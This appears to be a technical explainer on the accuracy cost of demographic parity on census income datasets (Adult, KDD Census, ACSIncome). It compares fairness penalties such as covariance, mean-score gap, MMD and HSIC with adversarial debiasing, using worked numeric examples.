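# The accuracy cost of demographic parity on census and income data: fairness penalties and adversarial training compared

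## What is traded against what, and how is it measured?

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into categories after learning from examples whose category is already known. Since about 2009, researchers who study whether classifiers treat groups of people alike have most often used one task, which is to predict whether a person's yearly income was above $50,000 from their record in a 1994 US government survey. The record includes age, education, occupation, marital status and weekly hours. An ordinary classifier trained on these records gets about 85% of them right. It also predicts a high income for a far larger share of men than of women, and for a larger share of white people than of others. Some training methods shrink these differences, but they usually make the classifier less accurate. The size of the loss depends on the method, the data and, more than one might expect, how the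 difference is measured.

### From a record to a prediction

Most classifiers of this kind first estimate the probability, between 0 and 1, that a person's income was above $50,000. A cut-off, usually 0.5, turns this score into a yes or a no. Yes is treated as the favourable prediction because, although it has no effect on anyone in the exercise itself, the task stands in for lending, hiring and admissions, where people benefit from a yes.

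The protected attribute is the characteristic used to define the groups whose predictions are compared, here mostly sex or race. Each group has a base rate, the share of its members whose recorded label is favourable. In the 1994 file, 31.2% of men and 11.4% of women have an income above $50,000. By race, the shares are 26.2% for white people and 15.8% for everyone else combined.

Demographic parity is the requirement that predictions be statistically independent of the protected attribute: knowing someone's sex should tell you nothing about the prediction they will get. For yes/no predictions and two groups this comes down to

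P(yes | woman) = P(yes | man)

Le Quy, Roy and colleagues (2021), in *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning*, describe demographic parity, also called statistical parity, as one of the earliest and most popular fairness criteria. They say its main drawback is that it ignores the recorded labels, which is also why it conflicts with accuracy. The base rates are 31.2% for men and 11.4% for women, so a classifier that matched every label would still give men a positive prediction about 20 percentage points more often. Closing that gap requires some predictions that count as errors against the recorded labels, though those labels may not be the right standard.

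### The datasets

Barry Becker and Ronny Kohavi, then at Silicon Graphics, gave the 1994 records to a public machine-learning archive at the University of California, Irvine (UCI), where the file is known as Adult. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Adult* (1996) lists 48,842 people with 14 features each. It includes only people who were older than 16, had adjusted gross income above $100 and worked at least some hours, a filter Becker applied. Many studies drop the roughly 7% of records with a missing value, which leaves 45,222. Of those people, 24.78% have incomes above $50,000, according to the original documentation, preserved in the University of Toronto's *The Adult dataset*. Men outnumber women by about two to one, and 86% of the people are white.

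The documentation gives the source only as the "1994 Census database", which does not identify a survey. In *Retiring Adult*, Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) rebuilt the file column by column from public records and traced it to the 1994 Annual Social and Economic Supplement of the Current Population Survey, a monthly survey of roughly 60,000 households. They matched 13 of the 15 columns exactly. Their reconstruction has 49,531 rows and, unlike Adult, keeps the actual income figure, so researchers can change the $50,000 threshold.

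KDD Census is larger than Adult but comes from the same source, the Current Population Survey. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Census-Income (KDD)* (2000) describes 299,285 records from the 1994 and 1995 rounds, with 41 features. The label is again income above $50,000, but it uses total personal income where Adult uses adjusted gross income, so the two labels need not agree for the same person. More importantly, KDD Census includes children, with ages running from 0 to 90, and lacks Adult's requirement of some paid hours. That probably explains much of why so few people in it have a high income. Le Quy and colleagues removed four migration columns that were mostly empty, then the remaining incomplete records, and kept 284,556 people. Of these, 6.1% have incomes above $50,000 (10.0% of the men and 2.5% of the women). Women make up 52% of the file and white people 84%. The base rate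 is 6.7% for white people and 3.2% for others.

The survey behind KDD Census sampled some kinds of household more heavily than others, and each record carries a weight for the number of Americans it represents. According to the repository, any real analysis must use these weights, though a classifier should not have them as a feature. Unweighted accuracy therefore measures performance on the records in the file, not on the population.

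The newest data come from the American Community Survey, which the Census Bureau sends to about 3.5 million households a year and which people must by law answer. Ding and colleagues turned its public records into five prediction tasks and distributed them as a software package, Folktables, as a replacement for Adult. Two of the tasks matter for the comparison of debiasing methods:

- ACSIncome has nearly the same question and filter as Adult: is the income of a working person over 16 above $50,000? The nationwide 2018 version has 1,664,500 people and 10 features, and 36.9% of the people are above the line.
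- ACSEmployment is about whether a person has a job. The nationwide 2018 version has 3,236,107 people, and its two classes are closer to equal in size, at 56.7% and 43.3%.

Folktables can produce the ACSIncome and ACSEmployment tasks for any state and any year from 2014 to 2018, so two papers that report on the same task may have used different data. *FFB* (the Fair Fairness Benchmark; Han, Chi and colleagues, 2023), a large comparison of debiasing methods, uses 195,665 people for ACSIncome and 378,817 for ACSEmployment. The sexes are nearly balanced in those samples, at 1 to 0.89 and 1 to 1.03 respectively, and the ratio between racial groups is about 1 to 1.6.

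"Race" needs the same caution because the surveys record several categories and most studies reduce them to two. Le Quy and colleagues compare white people with everyone else, which gives a ratio of about 6 to 1 on Adult. The ratio in *FFB* is 9.2 to 1, which matches a comparison of white people with Black people only. The two groupings have different base rates, so the same classifier can have a different gap under each.

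### Three measures of the gap

The most direct measure is the parity gap, the difference in percentage points between two groups' shares of favourable predictions. The groups have sizes n₀ and n₁.

Parity gap = | (yes predictions in group 0) / n₀ − (yes predictions in group 1) / n₁ |

A second measure skips the cut-off and compares average scores.

Mean-score gap = | (sum of scores in group 0) / n₀ − (sum of scores in group 1) / n₁ |

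Papers often call both of these ΔDP, and the shared name hides a real difference. Take ten invented people, five women and five men, with these scores:

| Group | Scores | Mean score | Yes at a cut-off of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.4, 0.9 | 0.44 | 1 of 5 |
| Men | 0.1, 0.2, 0.6, 0.6, 0.7 | 0.44 | 3 of 5 |

The mean-score gap is zero, but the parity gap is 40 points because the classifier predicts yes for 60% of the men and 20% of the women. One woman's very high score raises the women's average, but the other four still get a no. This classifier would look perfectly fair in a study that reported only the mean-score gap.

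A weakness of the parity gap is that it holds for only one cut-off. At a cut-off of 0.35, three people in each group get a yes, so the gap disappears. At 0.8, only the one woman gets a yes, and the gap is 20 points in the other direction. *Retiring ΔDP* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with four people, who score 0.35 and 0.55 in one group and 0.45 and 0.65 in the other. At 0.5, each group has one yes and there is no gap. At 0.6, the first group has no yes and the second has one out of two, so the gap is 50 points (the paper prints 0.67, which looks like a slip).

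Their remedy is to compare the whole distribution of scores. Let F₀(t) be the share of group 0 with a score of t or less, and F₁(t) the same for group 1. Both curves rise from 0 to 1 as t increases, and the distribution gap is the area between them. The papers call this gap ABCC, for "area between cumulative density function curves".

Distribution gap = ∫₀¹ | F₀(t) − F₁(t) | dt

At any t, the height between the curves is the parity gap for a cut-off at t. So the distribution gap is the average parity gap over all possible cut-offs, and it can be zero only if the two groups' scores have the same distribution. It is also the average distance one group's scores would have to move to match the other's. For the ten people, pairing the two groups' scores in order from lowest to highest gives differences of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, which average 0.16. This classifier therefore has a distribution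 gap of 16 points, even though its mean-score gap is zero.

Han and colleagues prove that the mean-score gap can never exceed the distribution gap. The two are equal when one group's curve never crosses the other's, meaning that the same group is ahead at every cut-off. This is often true of ordinary classifiers, and it then makes little difference which measure a study reports. For example, both measures are 5.99 points for their unconstrained network on KDD Census, compared by sex. The measures differ when a training method has brought the groups' average scores together without aligning the rest of the distribution, so the choice of measure matters most for models trained to be fair.

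The parity gap is still worth keeping for some uses, although the title of that paper calls for retiring it. If a lender will only ever apply a cut-off of 0.5, a parity gap of zero at 0.5 is demographic parity for the decisions that people actually receive. The argument for the distribution gap is strongest where the cut-off moves, as in the paper's example of college admissions, where the number of places and applicants changes from year to year. The mean-score gap is harder to defend as a final measure, because it compares average scores rather than the decisions people receive.

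The same papers also use two other measures. ABPC is the area between the groups' density curves, which are smoothed histograms of their scores. It runs from 0 to 2, and stretching or squeezing the score scale does not change it, but the densities must be estimated first, which takes more data for the same precision. The p-rule divides one group's share of favourable predictions by the other's instead of subtracting. A ratio can reveal disparities that look small in percentage points. On KDD Census, the base rates differ by 7.5 points, but the men's rate is four times the women's.

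A ratio such as the p-rule depends on which label counts as positive. *FFB* reports a p-rule of 96% for sex for an unconstrained model on KDD Census, but the benchmark reverses the labels on this dataset, so the figure compares the shares of men and women predicted to have low incomes. Combined with the parity gap in the same row, it implies that the model predicts high income for about 5% of one sex and 1% of the other, a ratio of roughly a quarter. The parity gap is 3.6 points whichever label counts as positive.

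### What counts as the cost

The accuracy cost of a debiasing method is the accuracy of the unconstrained model (the same classifier trained for accuracy alone) minus that of the debiased model, in percentage points. Some papers report a relative fall instead. In one of the comparisons by Han and colleagues on Adult, accuracy goes from 85.52% to 76.34%. That is a drop of 9.18 points, which the paper lists as −10.73% because 9.18 is 10.73% of 85.52. Both figures are correct, but comparing a relative fall from one paper with a difference in points from another overstates the first.

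An accuracy loss also means little unless we know how much the method narrowed the gap. Fairness penalties and adversarial training both have a setting, the fairness weight, that controls how strongly they act on the gap, and a low weight nearly always reduces accuracy only slightly.

A sensible lower limit for accuracy is majority-class accuracy, which a classifier gets by always predicting the more common label. This is 75.2% on Adult and 93.9% on KDD Census. On both datasets that label is negative, so the classifier selects 0% of every group, which satisfies demographic parity exactly and makes all three gaps zero. Perfect parity is therefore always achievable, with a loss in accuracy equal to the difference between the unconstrained model's accuracy and majority-class accuracy. The table takes the unconstrained accuracies from the networks that Han and colleagues trained, with sex as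 the protected attribute.

| Dataset | Majority-class accuracy | Unconstrained network | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 75.22% | 85.52% | 10.3 |
| KDD Census | 93.88% | 94.84% | 1.0 |
| ACSIncome | 63.1% | 81.78% | 18.7 |
| ACSEmployment | 56.7% | 81.78% | 25.1 |

On KDD Census, a method could erase everything the classifier had learned and still lower accuracy by only one point. Suppose a model predicts a high income for only 1,000 of the 284,556 people and is right about 900 of them. Its accuracy is 94.2%. Even if all 1,000 were men, the parity gap would be only 0.7 points, because they would be such a small share of the 136,447 men in the file. Both figures look excellent, but the model is close to useless because it misses about 95% of the 17,402 people with high incomes.

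Adult leaves more room for accuracy to fall, but the loss is still worth comparing with the baseline of predicting "no" for everybody. The unconstrained network beat that baseline by 10.3 points, and the debiased model, at 76.34%, has lost 9.18 of them. Reporting only a loss of "about nine points" does not show how little of that lead remains. On the American Community Survey tasks, the classes are more even and the baseline is much lower, so a loss of a few points is less likely to mean that the model has stopped selecting people.

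### Where the two families act

Methods for closing the gap can act before, during or after training. Those that act before training change the data, for example by re-encoding each record to reveal less about the protected attribute. Post-processing adjusts the trained model's cut-offs or outputs by group, which requires knowing each person's group at the moment of decision. Ding and colleagues tried one method of each of the three kinds on their reconstruction of Adult and on ACSIncome. Fairness penalties and adversarial debiasing both act during training. A fairness penalty adds a term to the quantity that training minimises, and this term grows with the dependence between predictions and the protected attribute. Adversarial debiasing replaces that term with a second network, which learns to guess the protected attribute from the classifier's output or internal features while the classifier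 learns to prevent it from succeeding. With either approach, the trained classifier can make predictions without the protected attribute, which is one reason Han and colleagues confined *FFB* to methods that act during training.

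## How does a fairness penalty change what the classifier learns?

Training adjusts a classifier's internal numbers, its parameters, to make a quantity called the loss as small as possible. For yes/no predictions, the usual loss takes −log(score) for each person whose recorded label is yes and −log(1 − score) for each person whose label is no, then averages the results. The closer the scores are to the labels, the smaller it gets. A fairness penalty adds a second term:

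Objective = prediction loss + λ × penalty

The fairness weight λ sets how much the penalty counts relative to prediction loss. At λ = 0, training produces the unconstrained model. At λ = 2, cutting the penalty by 0.01 improves the training objective as long as prediction loss rises by less than 0.02.

### One step of training

At each training step, the program takes a batch of records, calculates which way to move each parameter to lower the objective, and moves it a little. The six invented people below make up one batch, and the penalty is the mean-score gap. At the start, with a cut-off of 0.5, all six predictions are correct. The women's average score is 0.40 and the men's is 0.55.

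To keep the arithmetic short, suppose a step can change each person's raw output z directly. The classifier turns z into a score p = 1/(1 + e^−z). The label y is 1 for yes and 0 for no. The prediction loss pushes z by (y − p)/6, which moves p towards the label. The penalty pushes every woman's z up by λ·p(1 − p)/3 and every man's z down by the same formula, whatever their labels. The table adds the two pushes and multiplies the sum by 3, a deliberately large step.

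| Person | Recorded label | Score before | Score after, λ = 0 | Score after, λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman A | no | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Woman B | no | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Woman C | yes | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Man D | no | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| Man E | yes | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.53 |
| Man F | yes | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.89 |

Without the penalty, the mean-score gap grows from 15 to 17 points, because more of the men have a yes label. With λ = 2, the gap shrinks to 4 points. Woman B's score crosses the cut-off, so two women and two men now get a yes, and the parity gap falls from 33 points to zero. But B's recorded income is low, so her new prediction counts as an error, and accuracy drops from six out of six to five out of six.

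For woman C and man D, the label and the penalty push z in the same direction. For the other four people, they push in opposite directions, and λ determines which push is stronger. For example, woman B's label pushes z down by 0.075 and the penalty pushes it up by 0.0825 × λ, so her score rises only if λ is above about 0.91. The penalty has the most effect on people near the cut-off, whose labels the classifier was already least sure of, because the factor p(1 − p) is largest at a score of 0.5.

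A real classifier cannot adjust people one at a time. It shares its parameters across everyone, so it changes scores by changing how much each feature counts. Chuang and Mroueh (2021), in *Fair Mixup*, solve a simplified version of this exactly. Their classifier is a weighted sum of features, the penalty is half the squared mean-score gap times a weight λ₁, and a further term with weight λ₂ keeps the feature weights small. Without the penalty, the feature weights line up with the difference between the average yes person and the average no person. Let u be the difference between the average features of the two groups. The penalty takes the part of the feature weights that lies along u, multiplies it by

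1 / (1 + λ₁‖u‖² / λ₂)

and leaves the rest alone. If λ₂ and the length of u are both 1, then λ₁ = 1 halves that part and λ₁ = 9 leaves a tenth of it. The cost therefore comes from overlap. If the features that separate high earners from low earners told us nothing about sex, the penalty would remove nothing useful. On Adult, weekly hours and marital status probably do both jobs.

### What each penalty compares

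Training cannot use the parity gap itself as a penalty, because a tiny change in the parameters usually moves nobody across the cut-off. The gap then stays the same and gives no direction to move in. When somebody does cross, it jumps. Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2015), in *Fairness Constraints*, point out both this flatness and a second problem, that the parity rule is not convex. A convex function has a single valley, so a search that keeps going downhill reaches the lowest point. Without convexity, the search may stop somewhere higher. Every penalty in common use replaces the parity gap with a smooth substitute, and the penalties differ in which substitute they use.

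Zafar and colleagues use the covariance between the protected attribute and the distance to the decision boundary:

Covariance = (1/N) Σ (sᵢ − s̄) dᵢ

Here sᵢ is 1 for a man and 0 for a woman, s̄ is the share of men, and dᵢ is how far person i lies on the yes side of the boundary (negative on the no side). With two groups, the covariance equals the share of men times the share of women times the difference between the groups' average distances. It is convex for logistic regression and similar models, and computing it takes one pass over the data. The method minimises the prediction loss while keeping the covariance between −c and c. This is equivalent to adding a penalty, where a smaller c corresponds to a larger λ. Convexity guarantees that no other setting of the model has both a lower loss and a lower covariance on the training data, but it does not guarantee the same for accuracy and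 the parity gap.

On Adult, the covariance constraint changed some men's predictions from yes to no and some women's from no to yes. Zafar and colleagues also tried fixing how much extra loss to allow and then minimising the covariance. In one variant, the classifier could not change a man's existing yes to a no. It then had to give extra yeses to both sexes, and it was less accurate at the same level of parity. So the penalty alone does not determine whose predictions change.

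The mean-score gap is the penalty from the six-person batch, and Chuang and Mroueh call training with it "gap regularisation". It takes almost no computation, since it needs only one sum per group, but the batch must hold enough people from each group. In their *FFB* benchmark, Han and colleagues use batches of 1,024 on Adult and 4,096 on KDD Census and the American Community Survey tasks. A batch of 1,024 from Adult has about 332 women and 692 men. If scores within each sex have a standard deviation of 0.3, chance alone produces a gap of around 2 points, even in a perfectly fair model. In a batch of 32, the size *FFB* uses on its two smallest datasets, the gap would be about 11 points. Since the penalty takes the absolute value, these chance gaps do not cancel across batches. Training can reduce them only by bunching everyone's scores together, which makes the classifier less informative.

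Toshihiro Kamishima and colleagues proposed a penalty based on information theory in 2012, under the name "prejudice remover". It is the mutual information between the prediction and the protected attribute, meaning how much knowing one tells you about the other:

Penalty = Σ p(ŷ, s) · log[ p(ŷ, s) / (p(ŷ) p(s)) ]

The sum runs over both predictions ŷ (yes and no) and both groups s. To make the penalty differentiable, the method estimates each group's share of yeses by its average score. The penalty therefore needs the same sums and the same kind of batch as the mean-score gap, and it reaches zero at the same point. For small gaps, it is roughly proportional to the square of the mean-score gap, so its gradient with respect to that gap shrinks as the group averages converge, while the gradient of the absolute gap stays the same size until the gap closes.

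Kernel penalties compare whole sets of scores. A kernel is a measure of similarity, most often the Gaussian one, κ(a, b) = exp(−(a − b)²/2σ²). It is 1 for two identical scores and falls towards 0 as they move apart, and the bandwidth σ sets how quickly. Let K₀₀ and K₁₁ be the average similarity between members of the same group, and K₀₁ the average similarity between members of different groups. If both groups have the same distribution of scores, the three averages should be equal. Two penalties follow directly:

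Squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD²) = K₀₀ + K₁₁ − 2K₀₁

Cauchy-Schwarz divergence = log K₀₀ + log K₁₁ − 2 log K₀₁

The Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) uses two kernels, one for scores and one for the protected attribute:

HSIC = (1/N²) tr(KHLH)

K and L are the tables of pairwise similarities in score and in attribute, H subtracts averages from the rows and columns, and tr adds up the diagonal. With only two groups, HSIC equals MMD² times a constant that depends on the group sizes and the attribute kernel, so the two are the same penalty on a different scale if both act on scores. In practice, researchers often apply MMD to the network's internal features instead, which is stricter because equal feature distributions guarantee equal score distributions.

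Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer*, propose the Cauchy-Schwarz divergence as a fairness penalty. They prove that, for bell-shaped distributions, it is never larger than the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are, and they call this a tighter bound. The proof supports the method less than that term suggests, because it shows that a small Kullback-Leibler divergence guarantees a small Cauchy-Schwarz divergence, while a penalty would need the reverse guarantee. The method's measured results are a better argument for it.

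All three kernel penalties compare every person in the batch with every other, which means about a million pairs for a batch of 1,024 and 17 million for 4,096. The full Adult dataset would need two billion, so kernel methods work on batches. Liu and colleagues describe the extra computation at these batch sizes as modest. However, a batch may include few people from a small group. When the protected attribute is race, a batch of 1,024 from Adult has only about 100 people in the smaller group, so the 10,000 comparisons within that group still rely on data from only 100 people.

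### When the averages match but the decisions do not

A penalty on the difference between two groups' mean scores can reach zero without changing a single decision. For example, five men might score 0.1, 0.2, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.7, and five women 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.7, with a yes for anyone above 0.5. Training with the penalty could leave the men's scores alone and raise the women's to 0.3, 0.3, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.8. Both means would then be 0.44, but the same three men and one woman would get a yes.

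| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Mean-score gap | 18 points | 0 |
| Parity gap at 0.5 | 40 points | 40 points |
| Distribution gap | 18 points | 16 points |
| MMD², σ = 0.2 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| Cauchy-Schwarz divergence, σ = 0.2 | 0.54 | 0.49 |

Raising λ cannot help now, because the penalty it multiplies is already zero. Accuracy has not fallen, because no prediction has changed. Only the prediction loss is somewhat higher, since the scores of four women who were well below the cut-off have moved closer to it. This outcome can still give the classifier the lowest sum of loss and penalty.

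The covariance constraint does worse on these ten people. In logistic regression, the distance to the boundary is proportional to the raw output z, which has no upper or lower limit. After training, the average z is −0.22 for the women and −0.39 for the men, so the women score higher on this measure even though three times as many men get a yes. The constraint would therefore lower the women's scores. Zafar and colleagues acknowledge that they observed the link between covariance and equal decisions only in experiments and could not derive it.

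The same thing happens on real data. Han and colleagues trained a network on Adult with the mean-score penalty, using sex as the protected attribute, and averaged ten runs. The mean-score gap fell from 25.93 points to 1.30, but the parity gap fell only from 21.84 to 15.58. Reporting only the mean-score gap would suggest a 95% reduction in bias. On ACSEmployment, the mean-score gap dropped to 0.39 points while the distribution gap was still 3.30. The mismatch was smaller on ACSIncome, where the same penalty cut the parity gap from 9.14 points to 2.10.

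Liu and colleagues got much further with a penalty of the same form, cutting the parity gap on Adult by sex from 16.52 points to 1.29, though they lost more accuracy. They used fairness weights up to 4 and trained for 150 passes through the data, while Han and colleagues used weights up to 1 for their trade-off curves and trained for ten passes. Neither group tested which difference matters. Together, the results show that a mean-score gap near zero can occur with a parity gap of 1 point or of 15, so anyone who uses this penalty has to check the decisions separately.

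One remedy is to use a stand-in that behaves more like the cut-off. *Addressing Fairness in Classification with a Model-Agnostic Multi-Objective Algorithm* (2020) compares several on synthetic two-dimensional data and finds that a linear stand-in, like the covariance, tracks the true parity gap poorly. The paper replaces the yes/no step with tanh(c · max(0, f)), where f is the raw output and c is a small constant. This function is zero for everyone on the no side, then rises and levels off, so one person with an extreme output cannot dominate the average. The drawback is that a woman just below the cut-off adds nothing to the penalty, so the penalty does not directly push her output above it.

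*Understanding Fairness Surrogate Functions in Algorithmic Fairness* (2023) studies the remaining difference between a stand-in and the actual decisions. Only the yes/no step itself removes this difference entirely, and the difference tends to be larger for functions without an upper limit. Functions shaped like a sigmoid, the S-curve that turns z into a score, keep it within bounds. The mean-score gap already uses a sigmoid, but one with a gentle slope. If we make it five times as steep for the ten people above, the gap after training is 30 points instead of zero, much closer to the true 40. But a very steep curve is nearly flat away from the cut-off, which again leaves training with no direction to follow.

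The other remedy is to penalise differences across the whole distribution of scores. HSIC, MMD² and the Cauchy-Schwarz divergence, when computed with a Gaussian kernel, are zero only if the two groups' scores have identical distributions, in which case the groups have equal rates of positive decisions at every cut-off. Mutual information has the same property if it is computed from the full distributions rather than just the averages, but it is harder to estimate. In a test by Han and colleagues on artificial data, estimates of mutual information had a larger relative error than estimates of their distribution gap at every sample size. They note that training could also minimise the distribution gap directly, but leave this for later work.

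The kernel penalties lose this advantage if the bandwidth σ is too wide. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so at σ = 10 all pairs are almost equally similar, and both MMD² and the Cauchy-Schwarz divergence shrink to about (mean-score gap)²/σ². For the ten people after training, MMD² would be less than a millionth. A common rule avoids this by setting σ to the median distance between pairs. Liu and colleagues say they follow this rule, but elsewhere in the paper they give σ = 10 as an example of their main setting.

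The paper's test of different bandwidths on Adult is consistent with the arithmetic. With the fairness weight held fixed, bandwidths of 5 or more left parity gaps of 16 to 22 points, no real improvement on the unconstrained network. At bandwidths of 0.5 and 1, the gap fell to about 4 points, but accuracy dropped to 24.8%, which is the share of high earners in Adult, so the classifier was probably predicting high income for nearly everyone. Another experiment in the paper reached 84.7% accuracy with a Gaussian kernel and a bandwidth of 1, so a narrow bandwidth does not always lower accuracy this much.

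The table lists the weights that *FFB* tried for the mean-score gap and HSIC, and those that Liu and colleagues tried for mutual information and the Cauchy-Schwarz divergence.

| Penalty on scores | Does zero guarantee equal decisions at every cut-off? | Terms for a batch of 1,024 | Fairness weights tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariance | No | 1,024 | Set through c |
| Mean-score gap | No | 1,024 | 0.2 to 4 |
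| Mutual information, from average scores | No | 1,024 | 0.05 to 1 |
| MMD² | Yes, with a Gaussian kernel | about 1 million | – |
| HSIC | Yes, with Gaussian kernels | about 1 million | 50 to 1,000 |
| Cauchy-Schwarz divergence | Yes, with a Gaussian kernel | about 1 million | 0.000001 to 150 |

The weights differ so much because the penalties have different units. In the six-person batch, the mean-score gap was 0.15. HSIC with the simplest kernel, which multiplies two numbers, equals the squared covariance. That was 0.0014, about a hundred times smaller than the gap. A weight of 100 on HSIC can therefore be milder than a weight of 2 on the mean-score gap, so comparing two penalties at the same λ is uninformative.

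### What happens as λ rises

For any one penalty, a larger λ should give a smaller penalty and a higher prediction loss. The proof takes two lines. Suppose model A is the best possible at weight λ₁ and model B is the best at a larger weight λ₂. Write L for a model's prediction loss and P for its penalty. Then

L(A) + λ₁P(A) ≤ L(B) + λ₁P(B)

L(B) + λ₂P(B) ≤ L(A) + λ₂P(A)

Adding these and cancelling the losses gives (λ₂ − λ₁)(P(B) − P(A)) ≤ 0, so B's penalty is no larger than A's. It then follows from the first line that B's loss is no smaller than A's.

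The change is also usually gradual, because the classifier first switches the predictions that reduce accuracy least. Suppose the scores are well calibrated, so that 45% of people with a score of 0.45 have high incomes. For 100 of these people, predicting no is right 55 times and predicting yes is right 45 times, so switching from no to yes loses ten correct predictions. Switching 100 people with a score of 0.3 loses 40. A low penalty weight switches only predictions near the cut-off, and each further increase reaches people whose labels are more certain. A trade-off curve therefore typically starts out nearly flat and then gets steeper.

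The proof assumes that training finds the best possible model each time, which nobody can guarantee for a neural network. It also concerns the loss and the penalty, while a trade-off curve plots accuracy and the parity gap. In practice, *FFB* still found that larger weights usually narrowed the gap, but there are exceptions. When Liu and colleagues raised the weight on their Cauchy-Schwarz penalty from 0.01 to 0.05 on Adult, the parity gap fell from 6.7 points to 2.8, but it widened again at 0.1.

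### From the training data to new people

Even if a penalty reaches zero on the training records, the gap can reappear on people the network has not seen. A flexible network can fit the penalty to chance patterns in the training records, just as it can memorise their labels. In Chuang and Mroueh's experiments, small mean-score gaps in training did not reliably carry over to test data.

Chuang and Mroueh penalise changes in the average score along a path between the two groups. They blend a randomly chosen record from one group with one from the other, in proportions t and 1 − t, and follow the average score as t runs from 0 to 1. The ordinary penalty compares only the two ends of this path, so it ignores any rise and fall in between. The new penalty adds up all the movement along the way. This total is never smaller than the mean-score gap, so driving it down drives the gap down too, and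 it leaves the network fewer ways to satisfy the penalty by coincidence. In practice, each batch uses just one random value of t, which limits the extra computation. Chuang and Mroueh report a better balance of predictive performance and fairness on test data, including on Adult, but this experimental result doesn't guarantee an improvement for any particular model.

The risk is greatest for small groups. When Zafar and colleagues used all the recorded racial categories in Adult, "Other" made up 0.8% of the people, around 360 in total and 250 in each training set. That was too few to estimate the covariance accurately, and the classifier did not reach parity for that group.

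## How does adversarial debiasing work, and why is it hard to train?

A fairness penalty measures dependence with a formula chosen in advance, so it misses any dependence the formula doesn't capture. Adversarial debiasing instead uses a second network, the adversary, which predicts people's protected attribute. If its predictions beat chance, some dependence remains, and the classifier's next update makes them less accurate. The approach adapts generative adversarial networks, a 2014 technique that trains an image generator against a network trained to distinguish generated images from real ones. Edwards and Storkey (2015) applied the technique to fair classification in *Censoring Representations with an Adversary*.

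Let L_C be the classifier's prediction loss and L_A the adversary's loss. Both are usually the log loss from the previous section, except that the adversary's "label" is the protected attribute. The adversary adjusts its own parameters to make L_A small. The classifier adjusts its parameters to make a different quantity small:

Objective = L_C − λ × L_A

The minus sign rewards the classifier when the adversary's guesses get worse, and the fairness weight λ sets the size of that reward. Louppe, Kagan and Cranmer (2016) gave the objective in this form in *Learning to Pivot with Adversarial Networks* for particle physics, where the attribute to hide is an unknown condition of the experiment.

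### One round of training

In each round of the algorithm by Louppe and colleagues, the program first holds the classifier fixed and updates the adversary K times on fresh batches. It then holds the adversary fixed and updates the classifier once. Edwards and Storkey found that alternating single updates was a useful default.

The six invented people from the previous section can show what happens. Take the simplest possible adversary, which puts the score s through a single S-curve to get q, its estimate of the probability that the person is a man:

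q = 1 / (1 + e^−(ws + b))

With w and b at zero, every guess is 50% and L_A is 0.693. Because the men score higher on average, training the adversary raises w. The best fit is about w = 2 and b = −0.95, which lowers L_A to 0.657.

When the classifier updates next, the adversary's term pushes each woman's raw output z up by λ·w·q·p(1 − p)/6 and each man's down by λ·w·(1 − q)·p(1 − p)/6, where p is the person's score. The push from the labels works as before. The table uses λ = 4 and the same large step size as the earlier example. Its last column shows a second classifier step with the adversary unchanged.

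| Person | Recorded label | q | Score before | After one step | After a second step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman A | no | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Woman B | no | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| Woman C | yes | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.87 |
| Man D | no | 0.34 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Man E | yes | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Man F | yes | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.89 |

The first step cuts the mean-score gap from 15 points to about 4 and gives nearly the same scores as the mean-score penalty at a weight of 2. This makes sense because a single S-curve can only detect whether one group scores higher overall.

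The second step overshoots. The women's average is now 3 points above the men's, and man E has dropped below the cut-off. A penalty can also overshoot, but training recalculates it from the current scores at every step, so the next step corrects the error. An out-of-date adversary keeps pushing women's scores up and men's scores down until it learns that the pattern has reversed.

### What a perfect adversary would guarantee

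If the adversary always reached the lowest possible loss for the classifier's current scores, its loss would be the conditional entropy H(S | score), the uncertainty about a person's sex that remains once we know the score. If the score carries no information about sex, this loss equals H(S), the uncertainty before we know the score. On Adult, where about two thirds of the people are men, H(S) is 0.63.

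Knowing the score never increases this uncertainty on average, and leaves it unchanged only if score and sex are independent. So L_A reaches its maximum, 0.63, only when men's and women's scores have the same distribution. The distribution gap is then zero, and demographic parity holds at every cut-off. This is the core of the proof by Louppe and colleagues. Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell (2018) argue the same point by contradiction in *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning*: if any dependence were left, the best adversary's loss would be below H(S).

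The difference H(S) − H(S | score) is the mutual information between sex and score. With a perfect adversary, the objective is therefore

Objective = L_C + λ × mutual information − a constant

In the ideal case, adversarial debiasing is a fairness penalty. It penalises the mutual information between the protected attribute and the classifier's scores, which depends on the full score distribution and is hard to estimate directly, so the adversary is used to estimate it. A real adversary's loss cannot fall below the true minimum, so any error in its estimate understates the dependence and makes the classifier look fairer than it is.

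Louppe and colleagues prove that the solution is both independent of the attribute and as accurate as possible, but only if such a classifier exists. None exists on Adult, because the most accurate scores average out to each group's base rate, which differs by sex, so they cannot have the same distribution for both sexes. λ therefore sets a compromise between accuracy and independence. They also leave open whether training reaches the solution when the adversary gets only a limited number of updates per round.

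### Reading the score or the internal features

Louppe and colleagues, like Zhang and colleagues, give their adversary the classifier's final score, a single number. The other design gives it the internal features, the numbers that a hidden layer of the network passes on to the final prediction. Edwards and Storkey use this design, as do Beutel, Chen and colleagues (2017) in *Data Decisions and Theoretical Implications when Adversarially Learning Fair Representations*. Madras, Creager and colleagues (2018) also use it in their method, LAFTR, described in *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations*.

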